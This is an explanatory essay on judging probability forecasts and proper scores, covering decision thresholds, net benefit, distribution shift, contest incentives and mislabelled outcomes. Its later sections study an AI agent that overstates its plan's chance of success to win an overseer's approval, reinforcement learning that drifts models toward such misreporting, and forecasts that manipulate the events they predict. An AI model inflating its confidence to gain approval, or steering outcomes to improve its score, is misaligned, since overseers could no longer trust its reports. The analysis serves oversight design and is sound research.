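In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts answer questions that would resolve soon, not to measure the risk of extreme disasters. It deliberately used questions whose answers experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. They concede that nobody had tested whether its methods work for much rarer events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits to shrink as events become rarer.

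But they also argue that nobody can prepare for every conceivable catastrophe, so choosing which ones to prepare for requires judging, at least implicitly, how probable they are. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Probability Conflation* that a small error in an event's probability can correspond to an enormous error in its size. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, an event that is ten times less likely is a hundred times larger. They put α well below 1 for pandemics and wars, which makes the expected harm infinite if nothing caps it. They also ask for evidence that refining an estimate from 15% to 17% has ever helped anyone make a decision.

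Both sides therefore accept that a good Brier score on questions in the 10–90% range doesn't establish skill at forecasting rare disasters. Tetlock and colleagues are more persuasive on the need for probabilities, since a tenfold change in the chance of a pandemic should affect how much a government prepares. Taleb shows that the government also needs to know how the probability falls as pandemics get larger. Tetlock and colleagues accept this for extreme risks, where they recommend asking forecasters for whole distributions and scoring them with rules such as log loss.

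### What happens when conditions change?

A score describes the cases in the test. If a hospital starts admitting different patients or changes its treatments, the old score may no longer apply, and a new score can also be misleading. The corrected hospital program from earlier predicts a 60% risk for high-risk patients and 3% for everyone else. The table compares its expected Brier score in the original test with its expected scores on two other wards, where the actual risk for high-risk patients is still 60%.

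| Ward | Share of high-risk patients | Actual risk of the others | Forecasts correct? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 10% | 3% | Yes | 0.050 |
| More high-risk patients | 30% | 3% | Yes | 0.092 |
| Fewer high-risk patients, others sicker | 2% | 4.5% | No | 0.047 |

On the second ward, the score is much worse even though every forecast is still right, because more of the patients have unpredictable outcomes. On the third ward, the score is better than in the original test, but the program understates the risk for 98% of the patients, who have 50% more arrests than it predicts.

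*Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) shows that even a program whose predicted risks were exactly right under the old conditions will have an excess Brier score under the new ones, equal to the average squared change in risk. On the third ward, this excess is 0.98 × 0.015² = 0.0002, far too small to notice in the total score.

If only the mix of patients has changed, an assessor can estimate the new score without waiting for new outcomes by reweighting the old cases to match the new mix. For the second ward, each high-risk patient in the original test gets a weight of 3 and every other patient a weight of 7/9, which gives the correct score of 0.092. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, sets out two conditions for this method. Similar cases must have the same risk as before, and the old test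 must include every kind of case that now occurs. The third ward does not meet the first condition, so reweighting would give 0.033 instead of the actual 0.047. A change in the mix can also make the forecasts less well calibrated by exposing grouping loss, for example if more of the patients with a 10% forecast are now on dialysis.

Studies regularly find that AI models become less well calibrated when the data change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and others in which calibration deteriorated even when the models kept some of their accuracy. It also cites work by Wiles and others in which larger models with more training data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated, so the size of the problem may differ for newer models.

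Recalibrating a model before conditions change often doesn't help once they do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used temperature scaling to recalibrate satellite image classifiers on clear images, then tested them on images with simulated cloud. Under moderately heavy cloud, one model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 without the recalibration and 0.403 with it. Under heavier cloud, the recalibration made ECE worse but still improved log loss, so whether it helped depended on the measure. An alternative method roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud with similar accuracy, but none of the three methods in the study fully solved the problem.

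A change in conditions can also reverse a ranking. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways of estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be right. One version of its method, which uses the probabilities the model gives to its own words, was well calibrated on data like those used to set it up. But when the researchers moved it from one set of mathematics problems to another, it did worse than the uncorrected word probabilities. Another version did much better. When the language of the questions changed, its average Brier score was 0.14 and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.17 and 0.14 for the uncorrected probabilities.

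## Does the model with the better score lead to safer decisions?

A model can have the better Brier score and still lead to worse decisions, even on the same patients and under unchanged conditions. Doctors act on a forecast by comparing it with a decision threshold. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%, but the thresholds doctors would consider may cover only a small part of that range.

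### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad the two kinds of error are:

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) derive this formula from how bad each of the four possible outcomes is. The harm of a miss is how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it, and the harm of a false alarm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it.

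Suppose a surgeon has to decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a tumour. If missing a cancer that has spread there is 19 times as bad as removing healthy nodes, operating does less harm when the risk of spread is above a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5%. Among 100 patients who each have a 5% risk, operating on everyone does 95 units of harm (one for each patient with healthy nodes), and operating on nobody also does 95 units (19 for each of the five whose cancer has spread).

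### Net benefit

Once we have a threshold t, we can judge a test or model by the decisions it leads to. The usual measure in medicine is *net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006. For n patients,

net benefit = true alarms ÷ n − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Higher is better. At a threshold of 5%, t ÷ (1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel one true alarm.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a test flags 190 of them along with 400 of the 800 healthy patients. Its net benefit at a 5% threshold is 0.19 − 0.40/19 = 0.1689, which is as good as finding about 169 of the 200 cases with no false alarms. A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside lines for treating everybody and treating nobody.

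### Where the Brier score prefers the worse test

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares the two measures on invented tests and models for a disease with a base rate of 20%. In its main scenario, the disease is dangerous but easy to treat if caught early, so the threshold should be low.

The sensitive test is the one in the example above, which finds 95% of the sick patients and clears 50% of the healthy ones. The specific test finds 50% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy. There are also four models that rank patients in the same order but differ in calibration. For a patient whose true risk is 10%, they predict 10%, 23%, 4% and 1.5%.

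A test gives only a positive or negative result, so Assel and colleagues turned each result into a probability, the share of patients with that result who are sick. This is 32% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one for the sensitive test, and 71% and 12% for the specific test.

| Test or model | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
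| Specific test | 0.1169 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Sensitive test | 0.1386 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Calibrated model | 0.1386 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Model that overstates risk | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model that understates risk | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
| Model that severely understates risk | 0.1760 | 0.0921 | 0.0372 | 0.0076 |
| Treat everybody | 0.8000 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0.0000 |
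| Treat nobody | 0.2000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The specific test has the better Brier score but misses half of the sick patients. At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test's net benefit is higher by 0.071, equivalent to finding 71 more cases per 1,000 patients. The model that understates risk also has a better Brier score than the one that overstates it, and treating nobody scores better than treating everybody. Net benefit at 5% reverses both rankings, and by that measure using the model that understates risk is worse than treating everyone without a model.

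The two measures agree on the best of the four models, the calibrated one. Their rankings conflict only when both models being compared are imperfect.

The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two tests because the net benefit figures assume that doctors treat only patients who test positive. A patient who tests negative on the specific test still has a 12% risk. A doctor who knew this and had a 5% threshold would treat that patient too, and so would treat everybody, with a net benefit of 0.1579. The sensitive test would still be better, but by 11 cases per 1,000 instead of 71.

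The opposite can also happen. Suppose 70% of patients are sick, and unnecessary treatment is so harmful that the threshold for treating is 80%. One test finds 90% of the sick and clears 80% of the healthy, while a second finds 80% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. The first has the better Brier score (0.1090 against 0.1207), but the second has the higher net benefit (0.44 against 0.39).

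Assel and colleagues cite a study in which researchers picked models by Brier score and then recommended them for choosing drug doses in fertility treatment. In another study they cite, on the Zika virus, a rule that found only 29% of cases had a much better Brier score than one that found 81%. Assel and colleagues use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of developing a model, but they object to using it to decide which model doctors should use.

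### Thresholds that nobody would use

The Brier score is twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, so splitting the gap between the two tests' scores by threshold shows which thresholds give the specific test its lead.

| Thresholds | Test with the lower losses | Effect on the gap in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2.4% | Neither (everyone gets treatment) | 0 |
| 2.4–20% | Sensitive | 0.0066 |
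| 20–71% | Specific | 0.0282 |
| 71–100% | Neither (nobody gets treatment) | 0 |

The specific test's lead comes entirely from thresholds above 20%. A surgeon would use a threshold of 50% only if they considered removing healthy lymph nodes as bad as missing a cancer that has spread, and no surgeon in this scenario would. Yet the Brier score gives the thresholds from 20% to 71% about three times as much weight as those from 2.4% to 20%.

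Log loss doesn't solve the problem. It gives more weight to low thresholds, but it still prefers the specific test, by 0.393 to 0.418.

Accuracy measures performance at a single threshold, 50%. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of the three, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15%.

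### Averaging over plausible thresholds only

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism of the Brier score's range but not the conclusion that evaluators should give up proper scores. Their solution is to average the losses only over thresholds that someone might actually use. For thresholds between a and b, the calculation has four steps:

1. Raise every forecast below a to a, and lower every forecast above b to b.
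2. Calculate the Brier score of these adjusted forecasts.
3. Subtract the score that perfect foresight would get after the same adjustment.
4. Divide by b − a.

The result is twice the average loss over the chosen range.

Suppose 8% of the patients on a ward will have a cardiac arrest, and the nurses' thresholds lie between 5% and 10%. Program A estimates every patient's risk at 2%, and program B estimates it at 20%. A has the better (lower) ordinary Brier score, 0.0772 compared with 0.0880, because its forecast is closer to 8%.

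The adjustment changes A's forecast to 5% and B's to 10%. Their Brier scores become 0.0745 and 0.0740, and perfect foresight would score 0.0671. The bounded scores are therefore (0.0745 − 0.0671) ÷ 0.05 = 0.148 for A and (0.0740 − 0.0671) ÷ 0.05 = 0.138 for B, so B is now better. The nurses watch nobody with A and everybody with B. Because the risk is 8%, watching everybody is the right decision for most thresholds between 5% and 10%.

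A clipped score is the same for all forecasts on the same side of the range. On this ward, B's score would not change if its forecasts were 90% instead of 20%. A good bounded score therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts are useful to people whose thresholds fall outside the range.

When Flores and colleagues applied the score to the example from Assel and colleagues, with thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scored better (0.12) than the specific test (0.18). The order of all eight options was almost the same as under net benefit at 5%. The exception was treating everybody, which is better than the specific test at a 5% threshold but worse at 20%, and so ranks lower on average.

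However, the re-analysis's figures for the four models don't match the original ones. The calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.1386. It also scores worse than the model that supposedly understates risk, although a calibrated version of the same model should score at least as well. The re-analysis therefore doesn't show whether overstating risk gets a better bounded score than understating it here. The original net benefits suggest that it does. Converting them to losses and interpolating gives a bounded score of about 0.18 for the model that overstates risk and 0.20 for the one that understates it.

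Flores and colleagues also tested the idea on real records of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines differ on how high the risk should be, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One of the four models tested had been tuned to a threshold of 2%. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3%, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

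### Who chooses the threshold?

Both net benefit and the bounded score require someone to judge how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this judgement should be made on medical grounds. They reject the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises a statistic such as the sum of the two detection rates, because this treats the two rates as equally important.

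Medical judgement can still leave a wide range of thresholds. For example, a model may estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend choosing extensive surgery at a threshold of 10%, but clinicians from different countries gave values from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

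A range that wide can change which option has the lower loss. Suppose the doctors in the Assel example treat exactly those patients who test positive. With thresholds spread evenly from 5% to 20%, the average loss is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific test. Extending the range to 40% reverses the order, with 0.098 for the sensitive test and 0.087 for the specific one. A developer who chose the range after seeing the results could often decide which option comes out better, so the people affected by the errors should agree on the range beforehand.

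The right risk threshold for treatment can also differ between patients. Zhu and colleagues describe a cancer operation that might be worthwhile above a 10% risk for younger patients, who have more years to gain, but only above 20% for older ones. If a younger and an older patient both have a 15% risk, only the younger one should have the operation. Calculating net benefit at any single threshold means making the same decision for both.

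### One threshold or an average?

If one model has the higher decision curve at every plausible threshold, we can choose it without averaging net benefit across thresholds. The dispute is about curves that cross. Advocates of decision curves generally compare models at one threshold at a time instead of averaging, while Flores and colleagues prefer an average whenever the threshold is uncertain.

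Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show that at any one threshold, net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score always pick the same model. They can disagree only once someone combines thresholds, because they make different assumptions about how the harms change:

| Threshold | Miss, net benefit | False alarm, net benefit | Miss, Brier score | False alarm, Brier score |
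|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Net benefit keeps the harm of a miss fixed across decision thresholds, while the Brier score keeps the combined harm of a miss and a false alarm fixed. This difference matters little at thresholds between 5% and 20%, but it matters a great deal at high thresholds.

Millard and colleagues find that neither assumption holds in general. For example, doctors may offer people at risk of heart disease either lifestyle advice alone or advice plus statins. The combined treatment has a higher threshold because it costs more and has more side effects, but it also prevents more disease. The harm of a miss therefore differs between the two treatments, contrary to what net benefit assumes, and so does the sum of the harms. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the harms for the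 particular decision instead of relying on either assumption.

They also suggest adding a line to the decision curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach through recalibration alone. In the Assel example, the model that understates risk has a net benefit of 0.1483 at the 5% threshold, and the line would be at 0.1595. Recalibrating the model would therefore add as much net benefit as finding 11 more cases per 1,000 patients.

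### Weighted and decision-aware scores

Some thresholds in a plausible range may be more common than others, so Zhu and colleagues propose a *weighted Brier score*, which weights each threshold according to how many patients or doctors would use it. The score is strictly proper as long as every threshold has some weight. They describe the weights with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Two of their examples, Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15), peak at a threshold of 12.5%, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. Beta(3,15) is more concentrated around that peak. Turtel and colleagues used Beta(2,8) for a training reward.

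Flores and colleagues object that doctors can name a lowest and a highest sensible threshold but can't easily say how concentrated such a curve should be. The Assel example supports them, because the choice of curve changes the result. If doctors treat exactly the patients who test positive, the average loss depends only on the average threshold, which is 20% for Beta(2,8) and 16.7% for Beta(3,15). Under the first curve, both tests have a loss of 0.088. Under the second, the sensitive test has the lower loss, at 0.075 compared with 0.090.

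*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) considers developers who have several plausible threshold distributions and no way of choosing between them. It derives the score weights that minimise the worst-case decision loss for a given excess score. With three distributions, centred on low, middle and high thresholds, one point of excess score under these weights corresponds to at most 1.22 points of decision loss, compared with 1.75 for the Brier score.

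This better guarantee did not reliably produce better models. Sharma trained simple models on simulated data with four different scores and measured their decision losses under the least favourable of the three distributions. When the model had the right form for the data, training with log loss gave the lowest average decision loss, 0.00027, compared with 0.00030 for the new score and 0.00032 for the Brier score. When the model had the wrong form, the new score and the Brier score both gave 0.0170, and log loss gave 0.0177.

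Sharma also proves that no such guarantee is possible if everyone uses exactly the same threshold and the weights are finite around it. Suppose the threshold is 5%, the true risk is 5.1% and the forecast is 4.9%. The excess Brier score is only 0.000004, but the forecast leads to the wrong decision, which adds 0.001 to the expected loss, 250 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the risk and the forecast approach the threshold. The loss itself shrinks, though, so each of these errors does little harm.

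Sometimes the harms of each kind of error are clear but the base rate varies between hospitals. For this case, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a clipped version of log loss that fixes the ratio of harms and averages net benefit over a plausible range of base rates. The method assumes that sick patients look the same everywhere and only their share differs. In a demonstration on intensive-care records, a model that predicts deaths ranked African American patients by risk more accurately than white patients, but its probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. The method expressed both effects in the same units, so they can be compared. The records included too few African American patients to draw conclusions beyond that sample.

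Other decisions have more than two options, such as leaving a patient alone, checking them every hour or moving them to intensive care. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which studies decisions that depend on the weather, explains how to build a proper score for any such problem with bounded losses. The user takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and the score is the loss that results. A forecaster can't expect to lower that loss by misstating their belief, because the user would then choose an action that the forecaster considers no better than the one an honest forecast would lead to.

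A score can also be called "decision-aware" in the narrower sense that it never favors a forecast that puts the wrong diagnosis first over one that puts the right diagnosis first. The Brier score can fail this test when there are three or more possible diagnoses. *Minimal Superior Penalties* calculates the smallest penalty on wrong classifications that prevents such failures. In its experiments with ten classes, larger penalties tended to select models that classified better, but the gains were not distinguishable from noise and did not recur with 47 classes. The penalty is also the same for every wrong answer, so it doesn't make a missed cancer count for more than a false alarm.

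## When does a proper score stop rewarding honesty?

A strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy only under three assumptions:

- The forecaster cares about nothing except their expected score.
- The forecast does not affect the event.
- Whoever calculates the score knows what really happened.

McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster had no influence over the event, and most work since has assumed the same, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). All three assumptions can fail in practice, and a forecaster can then do better by misstating a risk.

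### Contests

Suppose a forecasting contest has 20 yes-or-no questions whose answers all depend on one coin flip. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and has a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A rival answers every question as if heads were certain, and scores 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The rival's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the rival beats the honest forecaster half the time. If another contestant answers as if tails were certain, the honest forecaster never wins.

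Paleka and colleagues point to a real version of this problem. A system forecasting 2025 American politics in September 2024 could have assumed that one candidate would win the presidential election. They also give a milder example, in which a single hidden coin flip sets the probability of every event in the contest to either two thirds or one third. An honest forecaster says 50% and has a log loss of 0.693. Someone who commits to one possibility averages 0.637 if right and 0.868 if wrong. With enough questions, and contestants committed to each possibility, one of those contestants will almost certainly win.

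This can matter even if nobody intends to game the score. A developer who tests many models on one set of related questions and keeps the best scorer may select an overconfident model that got lucky. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether current language models make overconfident bets of this kind. They recommend testing over several separate periods, because an overconfident model is unlikely to get lucky in all of them.

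A contest can reward exaggeration even with one question. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 91% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games reasoned this way. He built one model of the games and another of his competitors' entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

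Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much exaggeration helps. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for every question entered a five-question tournament against 30 others. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, 16.2% when distorting one answer and 17.3% when distorting two. The benefit of distorting a single answer mostly disappeared once the tournament had about ten questions.

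Another simulation had ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled group, some of whom got lucky.

A platform can also reward forecasters for skipping questions if it averages their scores over only the questions they answer. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 will, on average, worsen it by answering any question with a true risk between 10% and 90%, even if they know that risk exactly. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring an answer to every question, or using the crowd's forecast for any question a forecaster skips.

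They found a more serious flaw in the score that the public site Good Judgment Open was using in 2021. It averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and if it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. If the disaster happens, the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says p for the two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore has an expected score of

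0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

This is lowest at p = 74%, where it is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest forecast of 10%. Dividing by the full planned year, even when a question closes early, fixes the problem. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper score.

### Contest designs that restore honesty

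Paying every contestant according to their own score would keep them honest, but organisers often prefer a single large prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery instead. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + others' average Brier score − own Brier score).

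Contestants can't change each other's scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by minimising their own expected Brier score, which means reporting what they believe. The forecaster who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.9% if she reports 91%. In the coin-flip contest between the honest forecaster and the one who bets on heads, the honest forecaster wins 62.5% of the time.

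The drawback is that the most accurate forecaster often doesn't win the prize. With n contestants, no one's chance of winning can be higher than 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. A second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Contestants have a reason to be honest as long as they believe the questions are independent.

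That condition fails when one coin flip decides every question. Witkowski and colleagues show that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster in this case, since 20 copies of a question contain no more information than one. The lotteries also need a score with a finite maximum, which rules out log loss.

### When a high forecast wins permission to act

An AI agent may have to state how likely its plan is to succeed before an overseer lets it act without human review. If the agent's reward depends on both accuracy and approval, the probability it states affects the reward in two ways. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses what probability the agent will report in this situation.

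In the paper's running example, the overseer wants to approve plans with more than a 40% chance of success, and approves any plan with a stated probability of at least 70%. The agent values approval as much as a 0.09 reduction in its Brier score. If a plan's true probability is 40%, saying 70% adds (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 to the expected Brier score. Approval exactly offsets this penalty, so the agent neither gains nor loses by exaggerating.

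| True probability | Added Brier score from saying 70% | Value of approval | Agent's best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 30% |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 40% or 70% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 70% |
| 80% | not needed | 0.09 | 80% |

The agent says 70% for every plan with a true probability between 40% and 70%. If those probabilities are evenly spread, the plans succeed only 55% of the time.

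Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the agent's reward is a fixed proper score plus the value of approval, the agent is honest only when approval doesn't depend on the report, and then the report can't help the overseer choose. A more gradual approval rule doesn't solve this. If the chance of approval equals the stated probability, overstating by e gains 0.09e in expected approval value but adds e² to the expected Brier penalty, so the agent overstates by 4.5 percentage points. The overseer could correct for this by subtracting 4.5 points from every report, but the approval rule would still approve a plan with a 20% chance of success about a quarter of the time.

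Their solution is to accept the exaggeration and raise the bar to offset it. If the overseer wants to approve only plans with more than a 40% chance of success, a bar of 70% achieves exactly that. With the bar at 40%, the agent would report 40% for any plan with a true probability between 10% and 40%, and the overseer would wrongly approve all of these. The right bar is the one where, for a borderline plan, the expected score the agent loses by exaggerating enough to reach the bar equals the value it gains from approval. This works for any strictly proper score, and the overseer doesn't need to know how many good and bad plans there are.

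To set the bar, the overseer needs to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, which is hard to measure in a trained model. If approval were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, the 70% bar would let through plans with a 30% chance of success. If it were worth more than (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, no bar would keep out every plan below 40% under the Brier score, because the agent would report 100% for some of them. Log loss always allows a suitable bar, since reporting 100% for a plan that might fail has an infinite expected penalty, but clipping removes this guarantee.

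The higher bar also helps only the overseer. Lovén and Tarkoma note that anyone else who uses the reported number, such as a clinician reading a triage score, still gets an inflated one. To get honest reports, the overseer would have to base permission on something other than the reported number, or charge the agent the full value of each approval.

An agent can learn to misreport without planning to. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary reinforcement learning moves a broad class of models away from honest reports when they are trained on the Brier score plus a reward for approval. They also tested five of the theory's predictions in 540 configurations by sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the best. All five held, both for that model and for two other families of open models. The reward for approval was part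 of the set-up, so the experiment doesn't show how common such rewards are in deployed systems.

### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also change the risk that it describes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, so a forecast of p produces an actual risk of

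p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it equals the risk it produces. Here that happens at 10%, 60% and 90%, and all three forecasts would be honest. A self-fulfilling forecast of r has an expected Brier score of r(1 − r), the height of the arch, so the score improves as r gets closer to 0% or 100%. Forecasters normally can't control this term, but here they can lower it by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable.

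| Forecast of a bank run | Risk it produces | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run score equally well, although they are very different for the bank's customers. The forecast with the best expected score is a false claim that a run is certain, which makes one almost inevitable. Log loss rules out a forecast of 100%, but its best forecast is still about 97%, which produces a risk of 94%.

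The bank example generalizes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how forecasts affect events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest, unless it lies at an extreme. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5–10% were common. The error is small if the forecast has little influence. For yes-or-no events with limited influence, they construct scores that bring the best forecast as close to honesty as desired, but they prove that no score can do this for three or more outcomes.

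They also suggest training the forecaster in a way that ignores its own influence, for example by repeatedly retraining it on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts. If the forecasts stop changing, the final one is self-fulfilling. That forecast is honest, but it could still be 90% when 10% would also have been self-fulfilling. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had earlier shown that proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of scores that discourages it in a model with audits.

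Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of cardiac arrest under ordinary care and a 20% risk under close watch, and nurses watch closely whenever the forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% is then too high because the risk falls to 20%, and any other forecast is too low because the risk stays at 60%. Boeken and colleagues, who give a similar example about Covid-19, recommend a separate forecast for each possible response. The program can correctly forecast 60% under ordinary care and 20% under close watch, provided its forecasts affect the patient only through the choice of care.

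An ordinary proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts when people use them to make decisions. Suppose a program forecasts a patient's risk of death under two treatments, and doctors choose the treatment with the lower forecast. The true risk is 30% with treatment A and 95% with treatment B. If the program reports these risks honestly, the doctors choose A, and its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it reports 100% for A and 95% for B, they choose B, and its expected score improves to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Nobody discovers the lie about A, because the patient never receives that treatment.

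Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, so that it has no reason to steer doctors towards B, and adds a small proper score. The second grades only the excess score, which is zero for every honest forecast, however uncertain the event. This removes the advantage of making events predictable, but the assessor has to estimate the excess without knowing the true risk r. If the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − r)² on average. A single bank run or patient gives only one outcome, so the assessor can't use this method.

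### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Even a forecaster with no influence and no other motive has a reason to misstate risks if the records are wrong. Suppose a hospital records 2% of outcomes wrongly, in both directions, and a patient has a 0.1% risk of cardiac arrest. The records can show an arrest in two ways. Either the patient had one and the hospital recorded it correctly, or the patient had none and the hospital made a mistake. The probability of a recorded arrest is

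0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.021.

A proper score rewards forecasters for predicting the recorded outcome, even when the record is wrong. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and 2% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, with errors equally likely in either direction. The best report is then 2.1%, about 21 times the true risk. For a true risk r and an error rate η, the best report is η + (1 − 2η)r. With the same 2% error rate, a risk of 50% stays at 50% and a risk of 99.9% becomes 97.9%, so the distortion is largest for risks near 0% or 100%.

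Errors of this size do occur. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI search system decides how forecasting questions turned out. They also show that, with such errors, overly cautious forecasts can get a better log loss than honest ones even if few questions have extreme probabilities. With true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a 2% error rate, an honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.520. Raising every forecast below 3.8% to 3.8%, and lowering every forecast above 96.2% to 96.2%, reduces the expected loss slightly, to 0.519.

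The effect is much more serious for rare disasters. In the earlier example of a drug reaction, program A stated a risk of 0.1% and program B stated 0.01%. With a 2% error rate, the records would show a reaction in at least 2% of patients whichever program was right. A would score better even if B's figure were correct, because A's forecast is closer to 2%.

Adjusting both forecasts for the error rate would make the comparison fair, but the forecasts would then be very close, at 2.10% for A and 2.01% for B. If A is right, detecting B's error with the Brier score would take about 440,000 patients by the standard used earlier, compared with about 20,000 when the records are accurate.

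Errors in one direction can have the opposite effect. If the hospital misses a fifth of all arrests and never records a false one, the best report for a 0.1% risk is 0.08%, so the score rewards understating the danger.

An assessor who knows the error rate can reverse the formula to recover the true risk, but for rare events the result is very sensitive to that rate. If the records show arrests in 2.1% of patients and the assessor believes the error rate is 1.9% instead of 2%, the corrected risk is 0.2%, double the true risk of 0.1%.

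## What should a safety assessment report besides the score?

The average score still belongs at the top of a safety assessment, because it shows whether the forecasts contain useful information at all. Each check after it should catch a failure that the average can hide. In order, an assessor should report:

1. *The average score, its confidence interval and the score of the base rate.* This catches a program that has learned nothing, or whose score looks good only because the cases were easy.
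2. *The three parts of the score.* These separate a program whose percentages are wrong from one that cannot tell patients apart.
3. *A reliability diagram with an enlarged view of low probabilities.* This catches understated small risks.
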